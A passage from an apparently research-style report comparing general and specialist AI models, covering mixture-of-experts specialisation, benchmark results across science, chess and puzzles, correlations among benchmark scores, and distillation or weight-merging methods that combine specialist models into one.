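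The parameters a model doesn't use for a given token still add to the amount of knowledge it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts that used under 9% of its parameters for each token. A standard network with the same total number of parameters stored only about 1.3 times as much knowledge.

Developers usually let training determine what each expert does, although the name suggests that one handles medicine and another law. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts several models used for questions on different subjects. They scored each subject by calculating the average similarity between its pattern of expert use and those of the other subjects, then subtracting it from 1. A score of 0 means that a subject uses the experts in the same proportions as the others, and a score of 1 means that it shares no experts with them. The table shows the results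 for three models released in 2025.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Experts in the Qwen3 model specialised somewhat by subject, while those in the other two models did so much less. The general knowledge test had the lowest specialisation scores, as expected, because it covers many subjects. Even in the Qwen3 model, subjects shared many experts.

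Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that this training strengthens specialisation, because the reasoning version relied more heavily on particular experts in every subject except science, where there was almost no change. But the reasoning version's separation score was lower on seven of the nine sets of questions. It concentrated its work on fewer experts, while different subjects shared more of the same experts.

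These measurements show only where the router sends tokens. Legal and medical texts use different words, so a router that responds to vocabulary could produce high scores even if no expert contained any legal knowledge. Wang and colleagues also say that specialisation alone does not guarantee good performance. DeepSeek-R1 is capable despite its low scores, so a broad model does not seem to need a separate expert for each subject.

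### How fast the cost grows with breadth

A developer who wants to double the number of languages could train one larger model or add a second model for the new languages. The table compares these options using the doubling figures from *ATLAS*, with the original model set to 1.

| | One larger model | Two separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters to store | 1.18 | 2 |
| Training data | 1.66 | 2 |
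| Training computing | 1.96 | 2 |
| Computing per token of output | 1.18 | 1 |

Combining the languages in one model saves a lot of memory and some data but almost no training compute, and each answer takes slightly more compute. A mixture of experts could remove that increase. For unrelated facts, one model needs about as many parameters as two separate models combined, so the memory saving would disappear.

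The cost does not grow faster than the number of domains in either case. Armstrong's toy model is much more pessimistic because it assumes that total ability falls steeply when the same effort covers more domains. The scaling laws of Aghajanyan and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Suppose a developer divides a training budget equally among three separate models, so that no domain benefits from the others. If each model is the best size for its share, the part of the loss that training can reduce is about 11% higher for text and 21% higher for code than if the whole budget had gone to that domain. A generalist therefore loses fairly little by dividing its budget among three domains.

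A small difference in loss may still cause many more failures on whole tasks, because one wrong step can ruin a proof or a long computer program. The experiments also cover languages, images, speech and code, for which plenty of data exists. No comparable law yet covers skills as different as negotiation and engine repair, for which a developer would first have to collect much of the data.

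## Released general models compared with specialist systems

No scaling law covers laboratory science or car repair, but researchers and companies have compared finished general and specialist models in both fields. The general model is usually newer and often larger, so these comparisons rarely isolate the effect of breadth.

### Where general models lead

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions come with experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and a correct answer has to follow from it. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 54.9%.

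All four specialists belong to one family, Intern-S, because few science models can process images. The result may therefore be due more to that family's characteristics than to specialisation. Three of the four have 35 billion, 397 billion and a trillion parameters, while the developers of the leading general models have not published their parameter counts. Han and colleagues also ran several general models at their highest reasoning effort. They note that their comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of differences in size and training.

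One of these specialists, Intern-S1-Pro, handles ordinary language, mathematics and code as well as science, so it serves as the generalist in another comparison. It uses 22 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), its developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory compared it with a specialised biology model on 21 tasks about DNA, RNA and proteins. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 and the biology model 39.2, although both were trained on the same underlying data.

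The developers attribute the result partly to Intern-S1-Pro being larger than the biology model, though they do not give the biology model's size. They had also rewritten the data in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro. Two tasks account for almost half of the total difference. On one of them, which tests protein fluorescence, the biology model scored 2.6 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1. Without those two tasks, Intern-S1-Pro's lead would be about 8 points. The biology model did better on four of the remaining 19 tasks.

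OpenAI published a similar comparison for programming contests in February 2025. It had trained a version of its o1 model further on coding and added a hand-designed procedure that generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and chose which to submit. This system scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal, with a much simpler way of choosing among about 1,000 candidates. The result shows that a new general model can quickly overtake a specialised version of an old one, but not that o3's breadth helped, because o3 was newer and had more training.

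### Comparing models of similar size

An astronomy comparison gives a better idea of what specialisation adds, because it includes general models about as large as the specialists. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 204 text-only questions from the US astronomy olympiad. Another AI model, GPT-5, scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. The table shows the average scores for some of the models.

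| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 0.65 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 0.12 |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 0.10 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | Astronomy | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.02 |

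AstroSage 70B beat the general Llama model of the same size by 0.07, so training on astronomy probably helped. But GPT-OSS 20B, a newer general model less than a third as large, did about as well as AstroSage. When the judge was Claude instead of GPT-5, GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.49 and AstroSage scored 0.36.

The evidence from the smaller models is mixed. AstroSage 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 0.08, but that version of Llama appears not to have been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had that training, scored slightly higher than both small astronomy models.

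In this study, specialisation improved scores less than moving from one generation of general models to the next did. Lama and colleagues point out that nobody had built the specialists from the strongest general models available. An astronomy version of GPT-5.5 might well beat GPT-5.5 itself. A research group with a small budget may still prefer a specialist it can run on its own computers.

### Where specialists still lead

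General models remain far behind the best chess programs. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports Elo ratings calculated from 32 games that each language model played against eight chess engines. A 400-point Elo lead means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one. QUEEN, a language model that the researchers had trained for chess, reached 2,697, over 600 points ahead of OpenAI's Sol and over 450 ahead of Google's Gemini, but still behind the chess engine Leela.

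*Chessformer* (2026) describes a version of Leela with 191 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-OSS 20B, so network size does not explain Leela's advantage. With this kind of network, Leela beat Stockfish, long the leading engine, in several tournaments. Engines also search through many possible continuations before each move, whereas a language model must do any such search in words.

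General models have nevertheless improved a lot at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, was rated about 758, only slightly above an average player. Sol was rated a little under 2,100, the level of a strong amateur. The two studies used different rating scales, so the exact difference means little. The broadest AI systems are, like Magnus Carlsen, bad at chess by the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to him.

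Intern-S1-Pro did worse than general models on laboratory questions but far better at interpreting biological sequences, where it averaged 52.5, compared with 10.2 for GPT-5.2 and 12.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Intern-S1-Pro also has a dedicated component for reading signals such as heart or brain recordings. On nine tasks with scientific signals, it beat every general model its developers tested, in one case by 88.3 to 17.9. But those were small or older models that had to take in the signals as text or images, so the right input format may have mattered more than specialised training.

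**Protein structure.** Dedicated systems also lead in this field, but the most successful ones have become broader. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It was more accurate than programs designed only for particular combinations, such as proteins and drug-like molecules. Breadth within molecular biology seems to have helped, although AlphaFold 3 is still not a general model.

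**Car repair.** Partly (2026), a company that sells AI for car repairs, reported that its specialist model identified the exact variant of 19 out of every 20 cars, compared with 4 out of every 20 for the best general model. This difference probably reflects access to data more than skill, because the specialist could use licensed manufacturers' data and the general models had only the open web. The gap was smaller for finding the right part, at 75% for the specialist and 63% for Gemini 4 Argon. Partly ran these tests itself, so the results need independent confirmation.

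**Abstract puzzles.** ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a system must infer a rule from a few pictures. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (OTS, 2026), a system built for the ARC Prize competition solved 91.25% of the puzzles in December 2026, using open-source AI and no internet connection. Claude Opus 5, a leading general model, had scored 90.4% in July, though possibly on different puzzles. A purpose-built system can therefore match a much broader one on a test designed to measure general intelligence.

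### A model specialised in choosing

Developers can also specialise a model in one way of answering instead of one subject. TypeSafe AI's Jev takes questions on any subject but can only choose among the options it receives. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows five of the results as percentages of correct answers. Mistral 7B is a small, older language model.

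| Benchmark | Jev | Median of six frontier models | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 95.0 | 93.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 91.3 | 92.5 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (more reasoning) | 82.3 | 88.1 | 31.5 |
| AQuA-RAT (word problems) | 83.1 | 91.0 | 61.0 |
| MathQA (word problems) | 75.0 | 92.7 | 76.7 |

Jev matches the frontier models when it only has to recognise the right answer, but falls further behind as questions require more steps. On MathQA, it did worse than all 19 language models. Li and colleagues suggest that a language model can work through a calculation in writing before choosing an answer, while Jev has to choose straight away. Mistral 7B has much less knowledge than Jev but can still work through a calculation in writing.

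Jev lost the ability to work through intermediate steps, which helps across many subjects. An astronomy model usually keeps that ability and loses, at most, some knowledge of other fields. How much a specialist system loses therefore depends on whether its developer removed knowledge or a general-purpose method.

### One dimension in AI test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed these correlations across 591 models and 12 tests, using the method psychologists use to extract a general factor from people's scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in their data.

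Other researchers have found even stronger patterns across ten widely used benchmarks (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026) and across five (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar factor in tests of creativity.

| Study | Models | Tests or domains | Variance on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
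| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four figures are higher than the 40% to 50% typical of large sets of human tests, although the researchers used somewhat different methods. The research organisation Epoch AI similarly summarises models with its Capabilities Index. It gives each model a single ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best reproduce the known results. Epoch can therefore compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

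A model's position on the main dimension of ability can be a poor guide to a particular skill. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first dimension accounted for almost 70% of the variance, but that two more were larger than chance would produce. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, coding scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with MMLU-Pro scores.

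### Why a larger budget could explain it

A common factor could appear even if models had no general ability, because a developer with a larger budget can improve every skill separately. Suppose a model's score on each of five tests is the logarithm of its training budget plus a random amount specific to that test. Across models, the logarithm has a variance of 4 and each random amount has a variance of 1. The correlation between any two tests is then 4/5 = 0.8, and the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 84% of the variance. Among models with the same budget, the correlations would disappear.

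The factor is also smaller when budgets vary less. If the budget part had a variance of only 0.25, the tests would correlate at 0.2 and the factor would account for 36% of the variance. The models in these studies range from small ones that run on a laptop to systems that need a data centre. Human brains differ much less in size, which may help explain why the factor is smaller in people.

There is good evidence that training budgets matter. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores among publicly available models. Within each model family, scores on that dimension rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor, but parameters are only part of the budget, and newer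 models often have better training data.

These findings do not rule out a general ability, since a larger training budget could improve one process that helps with every test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training many models with the same budget on different mixtures of tasks. If skill in one domain still correlated with skill in unrelated ones, a general ability would be more likely.

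The choice of models also strengthens the factor. Most developers train language models on similarly broad data and aim to do well on the same benchmarks. If the studies had included many systems like Leela and Jev, the correlations would have been weaker.

### Domains above expert level

The strongest general models do well on the first of the three tests of superhuman generality, a count of expert domains. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In 2024, OpenAI gave the questions to people with doctorates in the relevant field, who answered about 70% correctly. Li and colleagues list scores above 90% for four of the six frontier models they compare, though some of the figures come from the models' developers.

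In mathematics, the best systems have moved beyond exam questions to open problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems. The same issue described AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

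Few people are experts in more than one or two of these fields, so a leading model probably has a higher expert count than any individual. But the count depends on how researchers test each field. The models that do well on written science questions did much worse when Han and colleagues asked them to interpret experimental evidence, and even the best was wrong 45% of the time. Across all 28 models, accuracy was also lower on questions that combined disciplines (32.0%) than on those within one (38.6%). High scores in separate domains may therefore overstate how well a model can combine them.

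### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring learning speed. It consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (actions the human needed / actions the AI needed)²

A score cannot exceed 100%, and an AI that needs twice as many actions as the human reference player gets 25%. The reference player is the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would score less than 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%, which is what someone would get by using about 1.4 times as many actions as the reference player on every level.

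No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's score came from ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a second setup that also preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

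The two setups used the same trained model, so the difference shows how much its performance depends on memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them. He objects to software designed for the benchmark. In an earlier test, such software helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a familiar game, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

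On this evidence, Astra learns such games in fewer actions than a typical person. But the score does not count the computation behind each action, and running the test in the standard setup cost about $26,000. The result may also depend on practice with similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra also came out after the format was public, so its score is weaker evidence of how fast it would learn something very different, such as a trade.

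### The weakest domain

A system's weakest score depends heavily on which domains are tested, so it is most informative when the tests cover abilities that nearly all adults have.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such a list, based on a theory of human intelligence. They divided the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth ten points. The table shows their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

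| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's, but its lowest score was still zero, because it could not store new memories as a person does. A later model could get full marks in the other nine areas, for a total of 90, and still score zero for memory storage. A person who could form no new memories would struggle to hold almost any job, however much they already knew.

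Developers can partly make up for this weakness with notes and stored conversations, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Those games are short, though, while a work project can last months. A language model without a robot body also can't do physical work, such as changing a car's brakes, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave such work out of their list.

Progress in a model's strongest areas also does not always improve the rest. In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, as intelligent but a step backwards in many forms of usefulness. That is one experienced user's judgement, but it fits the uneven benchmark results. The strongest systems of late 2026 probably have expert-level ability in more domains than any individual, and perhaps need fewer actions than a typical person to learn a simple game. They do not yet exceed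 people in their weakest basic abilities.

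## Experiments that put several specialists into one model

A developer whose general model is weak in several domains could train a specialist for each one and then combine the specialists' improvements in a single model. Several laboratories built models this way in 2026. Their experiments show how much of each specialist's advantage the combined model keeps, but they cover only specialists that began as copies of the same model.

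### How one model learns from many

Developers call the procedure multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Here it works as follows:

1. The developer copies a partly trained model several times and trains each copy for one domain, such as mathematics or web research.
2. Another copy, the student, receives a question and writes its own answer.
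3. The specialist in that domain reads the student's answer. At each token, it calculates the probability it would have given to every possible next token.
4. The training program adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The loss at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = Σ p(v) × log2[p(v) / q(v)]

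The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the student's probability and q is the specialist's. Suppose there are only two plausible tokens, and the student gives them 60% and 40%. If the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.45 bits. If the specialist gives them 99% and 1%, the loss rises to 1.7 bits, so training strongly pushes the student away from tokens that the specialist would almost never write. The loss is zero only when the two models' probabilities are identical.

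A developer could instead train the student on answers that the specialists wrote, but the student would then get no practice recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of making an unusual move at each step, it has an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 steps. It then has to continue from a position that never came up in training. When the student writes the answers itself, the specialist can show it what to do from those positions. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, gives this reason for using the method.

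The main alternative is weight merging, which combines the specialists' parameters directly, for instance by averaging them. It needs little or no training, but in the *Altair-Nidhogg* experiment it kept only 52% of the gains with four specialists.

### Six specialists at Kuaishou

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed test of distillation at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The researchers made six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter model, then combined them into a single model of the same size.

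| Capability | Starting model | Specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.70 | 75.73 | 75.60 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 62.90 |
| Business tasks using tools | 72.90 | 74.56 | 74.30 |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.90 |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 78.90 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 68.80 |
| Average | 70.10 | 73.67 | 73.57 |

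The recovery rate is the share of the specialists' gain over the starting model that the combined model retains:

(73.57 − 70.10) / (73.67 − 70.10) = 3.47 / 3.57 = 97%

The paper reports a recovery rate of 97.0%, based on unrounded averages. The rate is this high partly because the combined model beat the specialist by 1.27 points on perception. For the other five capabilities, the recovery rate is 90%.

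The specialists also improved only slightly on the starting model, which already scored 95% as high as they did. A one-point difference in the combined model's average would therefore change the recovery rate by 28 percentage points. Kuaishou had made a much larger improvement before specialising, by giving a public model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, further pre-training. This raised its average from 61.5 to 70.1 but lowered its general reasoning score from 77.1 to 75.3.

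Liang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the specialists had gained more over the starting model. It used a public 4-billion-parameter model and five specialists, in medicine, law, finance, following instructions and using tools. The starting model averaged 44.1, the specialists 71.0 and the combined model 70.4, a reported recovery rate of 97.5%. The combined model kept only 70% of the gain in medicine and 84% in law, but was slightly better than the specialist at using tools. Medicine and law may be harder because they involve many unrelated facts, though the researchers did not test this.

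Simpler methods did much worse on the six Kuaishou specialists. Three kinds of weight merging recovered 24% to 42% of the gain, and basic distillation recovered 30%. The best earlier method reached 79.8%. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the researchers' own method at a time, before a short final stage of training.

| Version | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, before the final stage | 91.3% |
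| Random training questions | 77.4% |
| Student starts from the original model | 71.4% |
| No extra teacher to preserve existing skills | 60.8% |
| Every token counts equally | 60.7% |

In the full method, the student starts from an average of the original model and all six specialists. It trains mostly on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the original model did not. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher to keep the student close to its starting point. Each teacher has equal weight in the loss. If every token counted equally, business tasks with tools would have about five times the influence of perception, because their answers are about five times as long. In a test of that token weighting, the student did worse on those business tasks than the original model.

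### Why distant specialists are harder to combine

Weight merging works best when the specialists have stayed close to the model they came from. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights whose product should be 4. One model uses 2 and 2, and another uses 1.6 and 2.5. Their averages, 1.8 and 2.25, have a product of 4.05, which is nearly right. But if one model uses 1 and 4 and the other uses 4 and 1, both averages are 2.5 and the product is 6.25, so the merged model is wrong even though both specialists were right.

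The weights of Kuaishou's specialists had moved far from the original model's because each specialist went through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Simple averaging of the weights still recovered 74% of the gain in business understanding, but the averaged model did worse than the original in general reasoning and in business tasks with tools. These two skills improved only when the weights were close to the specialist's.

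Distance also makes distillation harder. Liang and colleagues compared the student's 32 most probable next tokens with each specialist's. The overlap was 86% for the perception specialist but only 69% for the general reasoning specialist. When the overlap is low, the student often writes text that the specialist would not have written, which makes the specialist's probabilities harder to learn from. Averaging the weights first raised the overlap for all six specialists, so it was a useful starting point even though it produced a poor final model.

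General reasoning was the hardest capability to recover. After the main stage of distillation, the student had only 38% of the general reasoning specialist's gain. The researchers then averaged the student with that specialist and trained it for ten more steps, which raised the figure to 92%, but business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by almost a point. When the researchers left the domain reasoning specialist out of this last stage, domain reasoning fell by 2.5 points. The six skills therefore still interfered with one another, and the student needed continued training on each to keep them all.

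### Results from other developers

Xiaomi used the procedure to train a model with 309 billion parameters. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with the best teacher on twelve tests. On five of these, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, so no specialist had a gain to pass on. The table shows the other seven.

| Test | Student before | Specialist | Student after |
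|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom (using tools) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat the specialist on five of the seven tests, usually by less than a point, but kept only 32% of the gain in web research. Its recovery rate across all seven was about 91%. On the five tests without a separate specialist, it improved on three and got worse on two, including a drop from 90.1 to 86.2 in creative writing.

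By default, Xiaomi also rewarded the student for correct answers, so its result does not show that distillation alone can surpass the specialists. Upstage deliberately left out such a reward when it combined twelve specialists into Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* acknowledges that this gave up a chance to surpass the specialists, and says the goal was only to match them. DeepSeek's previous model had a training stage in which it learned from rewards in many domains at once. For its V4 models, DeepSeek replaced that stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. Upstage's and DeepSeek's comparisons with other developers' models cannot show how much of each specialist's skill the combined models kept.

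*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese retailer JD.com, combined five specialist models into one. The specialists covered science and mathematics, questions about images, reading documents, finding items on a computer screen, and understanding physical spaces. Across 19 public tests, the starting model averaged 58.1 and the best specialist in each domain averaged 70.9. Merging the specialists' weights equally gave 67.6, or 74% of their gain over the starting model, and a short period of distillation raised this to 69.8, or 92%.

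Merging may have worked better here than at Kuaishou because two of the five specialists, the document and screen specialists, had trained on several domains before specialising. The document specialist alone averaged 68.4, slightly more than the merged model did before distillation. Narrow training badly damaged some other skills. The science specialist scored 15.9 at finding items on a screen, compared with 51.3 for the model it came from.

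The two studies also differ on how much the details of distillation matter. Liang and colleagues found that swapping the student and the specialist in the loss formula reduced the recovery rate from 91.3% to 44.6%. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the same change lowered performance by only 0.4 points, or about 3% of the specialists' gain. A method that works for one set of specialists may therefore not work as well for another.

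### Combining specialists without further training

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculated the combined weights directly. The researchers took two public specialists, one in mathematics and one in coding, that came from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3. They had each specialist answer 256 problems in its own domain and recorded the inputs that reached each layer. They then solved for the weights that best reproduced both specialists' outputs.

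For a single weight, the solution is an average of the specialists' values in which each specialist counts in proportion to the average square of its inputs. Suppose the mathematics specialist uses a weight of 3 on inputs with an average square of 9, while the coding specialist uses a weight of 1 on inputs with an average square of 1. The combined weight is (3 × 9 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 2.8, much closer to the mathematics specialist's value because its inputs are larger. If the two specialists' inputs do not overlap, the combined layer can reproduce both exactly.

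The combined model's mathematics score depended on the quality of the recorded answers. Some of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. These answers were few but very long, so they had a large effect on the calculation. With them included, the combined model did no better on a hard mathematics test than a model made by adding both specialists' weight changes to the original. Removing them raised its score to the mathematics specialist's level when both ran in the same number format.

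The combined model averaged 61.1% over seven tests, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the coding specialist. It beat both because each specialist was weak in the other's domain. Choosing the better specialist for each test would have averaged 62.8%.

The next table compares the results. The "specialists" column uses the score of the relevant specialist on each test or, for JD.com, the best specialist in each domain.

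| Experiment | Starting model | Specialists | Combined model | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, six specialists | 70.1 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 97% |
| Public 4-billion-parameter model, five specialists | 44.1 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 97.5% |
| Xiaomi, seven tests | 74.7 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 91% |
| JD.com, five specialists | 58.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 92% |
| Olmo 3, two specialists | 31.6 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 94% |

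All five rates are far above the 18% that a combined system needs in Armstrong's toy model. But his specialists had almost no ability outside their own fields, while the abilities of the specialists in these experiments overlapped a lot. In the Olmo experiment, training on code alone produced 58% of the mathematics specialist's gain on mathematics tests, and training on mathematics produced 67% of the coding specialist's gain on coding tests. These specialists were therefore much easier to combine than minds of different kinds would be.

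Most of the evidence also comes from companies testing their own models. Kuaishou has not disclosed its tests for four of the six capabilities, so outsiders cannot check the 97.0% figure. The experiments with Olmo 3 and the public 4-billion-parameter model are easier to repeat.

### Would joint training have done as well?

Training specialists and then combining them takes more work than training one model on everything, so it is only worth doing if the result is better. A known weakness of joint training is that different tasks can push the same parameters in opposite directions.

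In 2025, Zeyi Sun and colleagues presented SEAgent, an agent that learns to use computer programs by trial and error. They trained a separate specialist for each of five programs, including an image editor and a word processor. The specialists completed an average of 32.2% of the test tasks in their own programs, while a single agent trained on all five from the start completed 30.6%. The researchers then fine-tuned a new agent on the specialists' successful attempts and gave it further practice on all five programs. This agent completed 34.5%.

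The order of training may therefore matter. A specialist can discover how to use one program without interference, and the generalist can learn from the result. But the final agent benefited from the specialists' practice as well as its own, so extra training could explain part of its lead. Each program had at most a few dozen test tasks, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

At JD.com, a model trained on all the domains together averaged 65.9 and did worse than the relevant specialist in every domain. That comparison favours the specialists, because they also went through reinforcement learning and the joint model did not. When Chang and colleagues distilled the specialists into this joint model, it reached 69.0, only 0.8 points behind the version that started from merged weights. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a joint model with the same methods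 and as much computing as the specialists and the combining stage used in total.

Broad training would still be necessary even if specialists clearly performed better, because all of these specialists started from broadly trained models. Upstage went further and trained Solar Open 2 with rewards in several domains before making its twelve specialists.

### Abilities that no specialist had

A combined model would be most useful if it could solve problems that none of its specialists could. Multi-teacher distillation does not train for this directly. Each question goes to one specialist, so a question about medical law would go to either the medical specialist or the legal one. If the combined model matched that specialist perfectly, it would also copy the gaps in the specialist's knowledge.

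Beating a specialist in its own domain is weak evidence of a new ability. JD.com's combined model scored 57.1 on understanding physical spaces, compared with 56.0 for the spatial specialist. Chang and colleagues traced this gain to strengths the combined model had drawn from other specialists that were better at parts of the domain. On one test, for instance, the spatial specialist scored 44.2, the specialist in questions about images 48.6 and the combined model 48.4.

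Yang and colleagues give two examples that look more like new abilities. Their combined model solved a geometry problem in three of four attempts, while the mathematics specialist failed all four. It also wrote a correct program to recognise numbers with alternating digits, such as 1212121, which the coding specialist failed to do in four attempts. But a specialist that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 24% chance of failing four times in a row, so a few such cases are likely among hundreds of problems. The combined model also scored lower than the mathematics specialist on the competition that included the geometry problem. Neither problem requires expertise in both mathematics and coding.

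Better evidence comes from a test that does require two skills. In 2024, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the company Sakana AI merged the weights of a Japanese language model and two mathematics models that worked mainly in English. They tested the merged model on mathematics problems in Japanese, and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The Japanese model scored 9.6%, the mathematics models scored 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%.

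Combining specialists can therefore produce a system that does something none of them did well. Mathematical ability may have improved less than the scores did, because the mathematics models could lose marks for reasoning in English. The researchers also used an automated search to decide how much of each model to include, and guided it with about a thousand other mathematics problems in Japanese, so the combination was tuned for the kind of problem it was tested on.

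Another experiment from 2024 supports the same conclusion. Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues trained two small sets of extra weights for a language model, one for mathematical word problems and one for writing code. They tested the model on word problems with large numbers, which are easier to solve by writing a program. Combining the two sets outperformed training one set on both kinds of data by an average of 12%.

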